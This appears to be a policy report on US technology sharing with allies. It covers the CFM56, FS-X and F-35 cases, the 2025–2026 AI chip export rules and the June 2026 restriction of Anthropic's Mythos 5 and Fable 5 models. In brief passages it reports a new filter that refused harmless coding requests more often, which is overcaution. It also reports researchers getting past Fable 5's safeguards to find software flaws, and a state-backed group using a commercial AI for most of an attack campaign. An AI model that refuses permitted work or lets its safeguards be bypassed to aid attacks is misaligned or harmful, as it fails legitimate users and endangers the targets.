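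The exchange rate also affected the calculation. A contract worth $100,000 counted as 13 million yen at 130 yen to the dollar but only 11 million at 110, so American firms needed more work to reach 40% when the yen rose. For the production phase, the governments fixed the rate at 110 yen and listed the parts that American firms would make. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) valued this work at $4.1 billion if Japan built all 130 planned aircraft. But the US Air Force planned to check only that American firms got the contracts, not what Japan paid them, so nobody would know whether they had received 40%. Japan later built only 94 production aircraft.

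The 40% measured revenue rather than work or profit. Royalties and licence fees made up about 5% of it, and parts that American firms bought abroad also counted toward it. A government that negotiates such a percentage still knows little about how many skilled jobs or how much profit it will bring.

Japan also had to give the United States, automatically and free of charge, any technology that it derived "in whole or in part" from American data. American firms had to negotiate a licence for technology that Japan had developed independently. In 1993 Japan asked to reclassify 12 items as independently developed. The United States accepted four, and the two sides still disagreed about the other eight in early 1997. Japan was reluctant to hand over data on disputed items in the meantime, while American officials held that everything counted as derived until both sides agreed otherwise.

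The technology Japan sent back was less valuable than Washington had hoped. Japan provided about 40,000 technical documents, but American companies and officials thought the aircraft's radar and one-piece composite wing were too expensive to produce. Lockheed, the F-16's manufacturer, did use some Japanese tooling methods in research for a later fighter.

Japan gained more in skills. It changed the F-16 so much that Lorell describes the result as virtually a new Japanese fighter, and its engineers learned to combine many systems in one aircraft. GAO thought they could apply these skills to airliners, whereas Lorell expected little commercial benefit. Mitsubishi, the main Japanese contractor, abandoned its own regional airliner in 2023, which supports Lorell's view. The Defense Department told GAO that it had effectively protected its sensitive military technology, but GAO replied that Japan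 had still acquired significant know-how that would otherwise have taken much time and money to develop.

Lorell blames much of the outcome on American policy. The Pentagon wanted to give Japan enough F-16 data to discourage it from designing its own aircraft, while Congress and the Commerce Department wanted to restrict the data. The restrictions gave Japan more reason to design its own. The United States had also forced cooperation on Japanese engineers who did not want it, and they responded by changing the design as much as they could. Lorell concludes that sharing works best when industry on both sides expects to gain technology.

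The United States kept its lead in fighters. Some American officials thought the radar for their next fighter, the F-22, was a generation ahead of Japan's. But the main reason the FS-X, renamed the F-2, never competed with American aircraft abroad was that Japan banned arms exports. An ally without such a ban might have become a competitor.

### The F-35

The later fighter research that used Japanese tooling methods led to the F-35. Eight allies helped the United States pay for its development, in three tiers. Britain, the only country in the first tier, contributed about $2 billion. In the second tier, Italy contributed about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. In the third, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each contributed between roughly $100 million and $175 million. Countries in higher tiers had more staff in the programme office and more influence over the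 aircraft's requirements, but no tier gave an ally ownership of the basic design. Some proposals for allied AI projects copy these tiers.

Partners can buy a complete stealth fighter, but the United States keeps the source code and controls upgrades. To recognise threats, the aircraft also needs mission data, which is a library of radar signals and other signatures. Most partners prepare this data in laboratories in the United States, which gives Washington influence over how well the aircraft performs. Britain threatened to leave the partnership in 2006 because it feared it could not operate its aircraft independently, but stayed after receiving American assurances. Israel, a customer outside the partnership, negotiated the right to add some of its own systems.

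Partners depend on the United States for as long as they fly the F-35, because the aircraft will gradually become less useful without software updates and spare parts. The F-35 programme office has denied that the aircraft contains a remote "kill switch", but the United States hardly needs one because it could withhold updates and parts instead.

The programme's partners agreed not to demand a fixed share of the work. Instead, Lockheed Martin and the other main contractors award "best value" contracts, choosing suppliers on price, quality and reliability. This suits countries with strong aerospace firms. British companies make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain's planned 138 aircraft are less than 5% of expected production. A country with weaker firms could pay to join and win little work. To keep governments interested, the contractors also gave some partners' firms work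 without open competition.

Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35. The United States announced Turkey's removal in July 2019, within days of the first S-400 deliveries. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 F-35s, and its firms made more than 900 parts for the programme. The Pentagon estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in future work over decades, while moving production elsewhere would cost the United States a one-off $500–600 million. Replacing the Turkish suppliers took time, so the programme kept buying some of their parts for more than two years.

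The F-35 has strengthened the American position because allies that might have financed a rival fighter bought it instead. But some allies still want to build their own fighters. Britain, Italy and Japan agreed in 2022 to build their next one together without the United States, and Japan intends it to replace the F-2. Turkey flew a prototype of its own fighter in 2024, though with American-designed engines.

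### How the three cases compare

| | CFM56 | FS-X (F-2) | F-35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the United States shared | Use of an engine core in a joint product | F-16 technical data and production licences | Finished aircraft and contracts for parts |
| Main safeguard | Sealed core, made in the United States | Withheld source code and engine technology | Control of software, upgrades and spare parts |
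| Division of work and money | Fixed modules, equal revenue, separate costs | About 40% of the budget to American firms | "Best value" contracts, no guaranteed share |
| What partners gained | Half of a very large business | Experience in designing a fighter | An advanced aircraft and, for some, much work |
| The leader's position | GE gained, but a French competitor grew stronger | Lead kept, but Japan became more capable | Strong sales and continuing control, but some partners plan a rival |

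The United States remained ahead in all three cases, but it spent far more than its partners on military research, which might have kept it ahead even without the safeguards. There is stronger evidence that a safeguard is likely to last longer when the partner has a good reason to accept it. Snecma accepted a sealed core because it got half the revenue and a way into the airliner market. Japan resented the withheld code and had the engineers and money to replace it.

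None of the three projects gave partners joint ownership of the leader's most valuable technology, whereas members of the satellite organisation Intelsat jointly owned its satellites. Two firms negotiated the equal split in the CFM56, and a formal theory of division might have produced a different split.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone who steals a sealed engine core gets one engine, and taking it apart would reveal the shape of the parts but not how to make the alloys or produce thousands of reliable copies. But a thief can copy model weights at almost no cost, so a locked room in a partner's factory would protect them much less than it protected the CFM56.

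Hosted access to a model is the closest equivalent to the sealed core, but users can still distill the model by training another one on its outputs. GE didn't need to watch how airlines used its engines, because running an engine doesn't produce the material for building another one.

The FS-X rule on returning improvements would also cause trouble in AI. If a partner adapted an American model with its own hospital records, the result would be derived "in part" from American technology under the FS-X definition. The partner would then have to return the improved model free of charge, even though the valuable addition was its own data. A narrower rule would require the two sides to separate what the original model contributed from what the new data added, which is probably harder than deciding who developed a radio or a radar.

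AI also advances much faster than jet engines and fighters did. The CFM56 partners took about four years from their first meeting to found the joint company, and the FS-X took almost five from the first talks to the start of development. If the American lead over China in AI is four to nine months, five years is roughly seven to 15 times as long. An agreement that listed particular models, as the F-2 agreement listed parts, would be out of date before anyone signed it. An AI agreement would have to cover future versions and specify who approves them, as Ford's licence for the Rolls-Royce project did.

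The fast pace of AI also gives the leader less leverage over its customers. A company can switch AI models within months, while an air force that buys the F-35 depends on American support for decades. A threat to cut off access is therefore weaker for ordinary commercial uses than it was against Turkey, though it could still matter to a defence ministry that needs the best model.

Finally, governments were the only buyers of the FS-X and the F-35, so they could decide where some of the work went. Most AI customers are private companies and individuals, who have no reason to pay more so that a partner's firms get a fixed share. The CFM56 is a better precedent for AI, because GE and Snecma also sold mainly to private customers and agreed on a division that did not depend on any government's budget. But both companies put money and working technology into a product that neither wanted to build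 alone. A partner that brings only customers or a site for a data centre has less to bargain with.

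## How do US export rules decide which partners get AI chips?

The US government sorts most buyers of AI chips by general rules because Nvidia and its competitors sell the chips all over the world. GE, by contrast, needed one export licence for one French partner, and President Nixon decided on it himself. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the general rules. It has changed its approach several times since January 2025, and its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

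### The checks on a sale

The Rubin chips planned for Narvik may never enter the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. US law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Leading chip plants all use American machines or software, so the rule applies to nearly every advanced AI chip, including any that a European company designs. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the foreign direct product rule for such chips to "any location worldwide". The government has since scrapped most of the Diffusion Rule, but the worldwide coverage remains, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

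The seller then **classifies** the chip, mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class, and today's leading AI chips all far exceed that.

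The bureau next considers the chips' **destination**, using lettered country groups. Group D:5 contains the states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and chips sent there need a licence. So do chips sent to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which raise other security concerns. Norway is in A:5, a group of close partners, and chips don't need a licence merely because they are going there. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates, which had promised large investments in the United States, from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, making more licence exceptions available.

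The **end user** can trigger a licence requirement even in a friendly country. Exports to a company anywhere in the world need a licence if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 state. One example in Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations is a Chinese cloud company that runs a data centre abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that this requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it had stayed in force while the government was ignoring that rule.

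Sellers must also check the Entity List, which names foreign companies that face special restrictions. A rule that would extend those restrictions to companies owned by listed firms is on hold until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The **end use** is what the buyer will do with the chips. Some uses, such as developing weapons, have long required a licence. The November 2026 rule added another use, renting out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

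If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter looks for an exception and applies for a licence if there isn't one. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, data centre operators that meet strict security standards have been able to qualify in advance as "validated end-users" since October 2024. Exporters can then ship to them under one general authorization instead of many separate licences.

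Whether a buyer gets chips depends largely on whether officials start from a presumption of denial, which applicants rarely overcome, or judge each application on its merits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of certain chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. The government takes a percentage of these sales. But the bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. It could still rent chips in Kuala Lumpur, because renting needed no licence until November.

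### Two attempts at a worldwide system

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed states and Macau could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, fell into a middle tier with limits on how many chips they could buy.

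The basic limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. Companies that passed security checks could get more. An approved company from the top tier could build in many countries without separate licences, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. To place 50,000 chips in Malaysia, it would have needed more than 700,000 in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule's official text, also put the first export controls on the weights of some advanced models.

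The rule would have kept most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and among its closest allies, and it would have given middle-tier states a reason to improve their security. But it treated many friendly countries as risks. It put ten members of the European Union in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although all 27 share a single market. Partners as well as industry protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies were generally due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

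The government drafted a replacement in early 2026 but never published it. According to press reports that March, the draft would have required a licence to export AI chips to any country, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Buyers of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would have faced a simple review. Larger orders would have needed advance clearance, and the buyers might have had to disclose business details or admit American inspectors. If one company wanted more than about 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and match the purchase with investment in AI data centres in the United States.

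The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in mid-March 2026. The draft would have burdened the closest allies more than the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted them from almost all limits. Narvik's 30,000 Rubin chips, for example, would have fallen into the middle band. The draft would also have turned a security control into a means of raising investment. A limit meant to stop diversion should depend on how well the buyer protects its chips, and investing in US data centres doesn't improve that protection.

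From the withdrawal until November, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not in force, and Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty about which parts of it still applied to exporters.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. Following an executive order, the rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding but may change after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

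It mainly targets a gap in the older controls. The bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in Malaysia.

The new rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 state. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The bureau expects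 sellers and data centres to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. It will judge licence applications case by case.

The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Thai operator buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese AI developer. The operator now needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved, because US rules treat a change of use within a country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

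Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the government's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal can be contested. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if the government now treats what they did as unlawful.

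Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can be used for recommending content and for developing AI models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, does both. An operator who rents out chips may need to see what the customer is running, which most customers would prefer to keep private.

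### How much is 12 million TPP?

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up over all the chips concerned. With H100s, the sum is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The usual figure of about 760 is therefore right for both the H100 and the H200, which has more memory but the same peak speed. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit numbers.

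| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | about 17,500 | about 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a customer would pass the limit with its second rack. Nvidia advertises a higher speed for Rubin when it runs models with 4-bit numbers. If that speed counted, each chip's TPP would be 200,000 and about 60 chips would pass the limit. Even at the lower TPP, Narvik's 30,000 chips have roughly 350 times the threshold.

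The threshold is far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. They could train a smaller model much sooner. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same TPP, which would be five months on 758 chips. The threshold therefore affects Chinese companies that want to experiment or run models for many users, as well as those that want to train the largest models.

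A fixed TPP threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve, unless the bureau raises it. That may be deliberate, since better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. But it could soon require a small cloud company to get a licence to rent a single rack to a Chinese customer.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and copy data as if they were a single site. A Chinese developer might try to get 7,000 H100s by renting 700 from each of ten unconnected companies, so that no operator passes the limit. It could run a finished model on these chips quite easily. Training one large model would be harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on both the threshold and how chips are counted towards it, so either may change.

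### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The other large change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

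The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. These sales must still be reported, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the frequency as monthly. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules for the same chips, depending only on who owns each data centre. The table applies the rule to hypothetical sales.

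| Who gets the chips, and where | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- |
| A British company, for a site in Norway with European customers | No |
| The same company, which then rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the end use |
| A Chinese cloud company, for its own site in Norway | Yes, because of the end user, with a presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company, for a site in Malaysia with Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
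| An American company, for a site in Malaysia with Malaysian customers | No, but the sale must appear in the reports |
| The same American company, which then rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the end use |

The exclusion is practical because a handful of large American companies account for much of the demand, and US authorities can inspect their records and punish them at home. But it is a poor measure of risk, since a well-run Singaporean bank with 500 chips in its own building needs a licence while a new American company with no record of compliance doesn't. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for approval.

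Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required chip plants such as TSMC's to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. It allowed several ways to overcome this presumption, but the November rule removes some of them for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. A Malaysian company that designs an advanced processor for some other purpose may therefore find it harder to get the chip made.

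Finally, the rule formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. Companies in Poland and Switzerland no longer have to wonder whether the middle-tier limits will return. But the foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide reach, so Washington can still impose new limits on any country without first establishing authority over the chips.

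### Diversion and the objections

The government's best evidence is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia.

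Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling, which was already illegal, but its rental business exploited a gap in the law. The November rule covers such rentals through its control on data centres. It addresses smuggling by requiring licences for the five countries, which lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave. In the Megaspeed case, officials were asking for records after the sales. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead.

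The case also suggests an enforcement failure that new rules alone won't fix. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. The bureau may struggle with applications from five countries if it was slow to act on one suspect company. Smugglers can also move to a country that isn't on the list, although under the rule, states that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a worse position in the US export control system.

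How much the rule harms the affected countries depends on how quickly the US grants licences. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia's government has told data centres to comply. Part of the industry serves Chinese customers, so some of the slowdown would be intended, but delays for a Malaysian hospital or university would be an unintended side effect.

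Investors also have to guess which rules will apply when a data centre is finished. Malaysian buyers faced a cap in January 2025, learned in May that the US government would not enforce it, and now need licences. Congress may tighten the rules further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking chips and letting Congress review licences for sales to China.

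Singapore's position is the most awkward because it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, but is also on the list of risky destinations. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a government statement that Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Singapore had helped American agents inspect Megaspeed in 2025, but neither that help nor its coalition membership kept it off the list. The Emirates, by contrast, moved to a better country group four months earlier.

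Singapore has responded by offering more oversight in exchange for better access. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Checks on chip use would address diversion more directly than a test based on where a company is headquartered.

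## On what terms can allies use the most capable models?

A bank in Singapore can use an American AI model without buying chips, because the developer or a cloud company runs the model for it. Chip licences therefore determine only part of allies' access to AI. The developer decides who may use its model, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule the developer within hours.

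### Five kinds of access

| Form of access | What the partner gets | Who can cut it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | The same hosted service as any other customer, with safeguards against misuse | The developer, the cloud company that resells the model, or the US government |
| Vetted access list | Hosted use of a stronger or less restricted model, for approved organisations only | The same three, and the developer can also drop a single organisation |
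| Testing by an AI safety institute | Temporary use, often before release, to measure what the model can do | The developer or the US government |
| Hosting in the partner's data centres | A model that runs inside the country while the developer keeps control of the weights | The developer or the US government. The host state can also shut the site |
| Possession of the weights | A copy that the partner runs itself | Nobody, though the developer can withhold newer versions |

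Buying the same model from a second cloud company gives little protection against losing access to it. In June, customers of several large cloud platforms lost access to the same two models at the same time because the government's order applied to the developer, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper on what AI export controls mean for allies' cyber defence (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

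AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), are government bodies that test models. Their tests can reveal a model's dangers to an ally, but testing doesn't give the ally's power companies access to the model to find flaws in their own software.

An ally that hosts a model within its borders keeps sensitive data under its own law but still depends on the developer. For now, allies that want to hold the weights themselves mostly have to use open-weight models, and the strongest of those are Chinese. Running even free weights requires expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of such weights, because reports in July suggested that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models.

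### Who got Mythos first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity firms. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with roughly 50 organisations and gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

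Few allied governments had any access at this stage. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a handful of countries, including Britain, could run evaluations, and that European Union institutions openly demanded access. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

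Five weeks later, after talks with the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, names 15 countries with new members, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. The members worked in fields such as health care, power, water and communications, and Anthropic did not publish their names. A water company in an allied country could therefore have access while that country's cyber agency did not.

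### The June withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws.

On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic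 crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

The U.S. government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the order. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model whose safeguards had failed, and that the controls followed within two hours. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. It tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, and found that all could produce the one working attack that Fable 5 had produced. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in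 that result, and the government has not published its own evidence.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic and the administration had been in dispute over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Allied users could therefore lose access to a model because of an unrelated dispute between its developer and the administration.

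On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the company, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Although Anthropic had received a legal order and OpenAI only a request, a company in Germany had to wait for either developer's newest model.

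The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious use. The Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to DW. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but rejected harmless coding requests more often than before.

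Allies regained access to Mythos 5 more slowly than American organisations. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to American organisations and was still discussing foreign partners' access with the government. In August, Anthropic widened access for cyber defenders through security companies and a programme that verifies users, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

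### Ankara and the early-access framework

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back. AI was barely on the official agenda, but European allies complained privately that Washington decided which of them could use the models best at finding security flaws. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that if allies moved first, they could benefit from any ability available to their adversaries. Woodward and Rogoyski recount an earlier warning from France's president that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

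Allies also don't know how a new American testing system will affect them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. But in October Michael called export controls an appropriate way to keep uncooperative companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). After the events of June, developers may not feel free to refuse the government early access.

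The government had not published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

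There is little evidence on sharing. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so a developer could then work with the British and US governments at once, but most of that testing probably came before the executive order. AISI and its American counterpart also assessed Kimi K3 together in July, but neither needed an American developer's permission to test a Chinese model. After the June dispute, Anthropic committed to giving US agencies early access, and its commitments neither include nor exclude allied agencies.

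If the framework bars sharing before release, an allied institute could lose up to 30 days of preparation, because it would start testing on the same day that attackers could open accounts.

### What the November rule removed

The rule of 19 November 2026 abolished 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's separate export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The category had excluded open-weight models, and an exception had allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to export closed weights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

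The government relied on two other powers in June, and abolishing that category doesn't affect them. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the bureau could also publish a general control under a temporary category for new technologies, which would at least give every developer the same threshold.

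A court might still find that these powers don't cover hosted models. The bureau's old advice on network access applied to software as well as computing power, and the remote access bill in Congress suggests that the bureau needs new authority. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' military intelligence to require licences for every foreigner worldwide. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government ended the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing to decide. The November rule doesn't settle the question either, because it controls data centre chips rather than access to a model.

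Allies may have lost some predictability when the category was removed. Under it, they knew in advance which models were covered and which countries' companies were exempt. Under the remaining powers, officials judge each case, and a company may not learn of a decision until it receives the letter.

### Do allied defenders need these models?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable tools. The abilities that lead a government to restrict a model are the same ones defenders need, so a country that cannot train its own frontier model depends on a foreign government for access. Their paper recommends that the United States publish its criteria for restrictions and give priority access to allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks.

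The claim about attackers is well supported. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an ordinary commercial AI service to attack about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product the group misused.

Open-weight models were still well behind the best closed models in July. Given 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target. The best closed models did so about 20 times, though the testers had turned off some of those models' safeguards. The paper appeared in August, and its case became stronger in September, when Zhipu's new model came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

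That was about five months after Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to defenders. Organisations that joined in April had the whole period to find and repair flaws before a comparable Chinese model existed. Those that joined on 2 June had missed the first eight weeks, more than a third of the period, and most allied organisations never got access. This compares only two models, but it suggests priority access is most valuable in the first few months.

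For software that everyone uses, allies need access to the models less than it appears. When an American company repairs a flaw in an operating system, Estonian users get the repair too, and Glasswing members also scan open-source software. Lack of access hurts allies more on systems that no Glasswing member checks, such as a national tax database or the controls of a local power grid.

Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Older models can review code, sort alerts and decide which repairs are urgent. For a government with little money, fixing the basics is probably a better investment than a frontier model. The argument for priority access is therefore strongest for a few capable teams that have already fixed the basics.

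### The case for withholding

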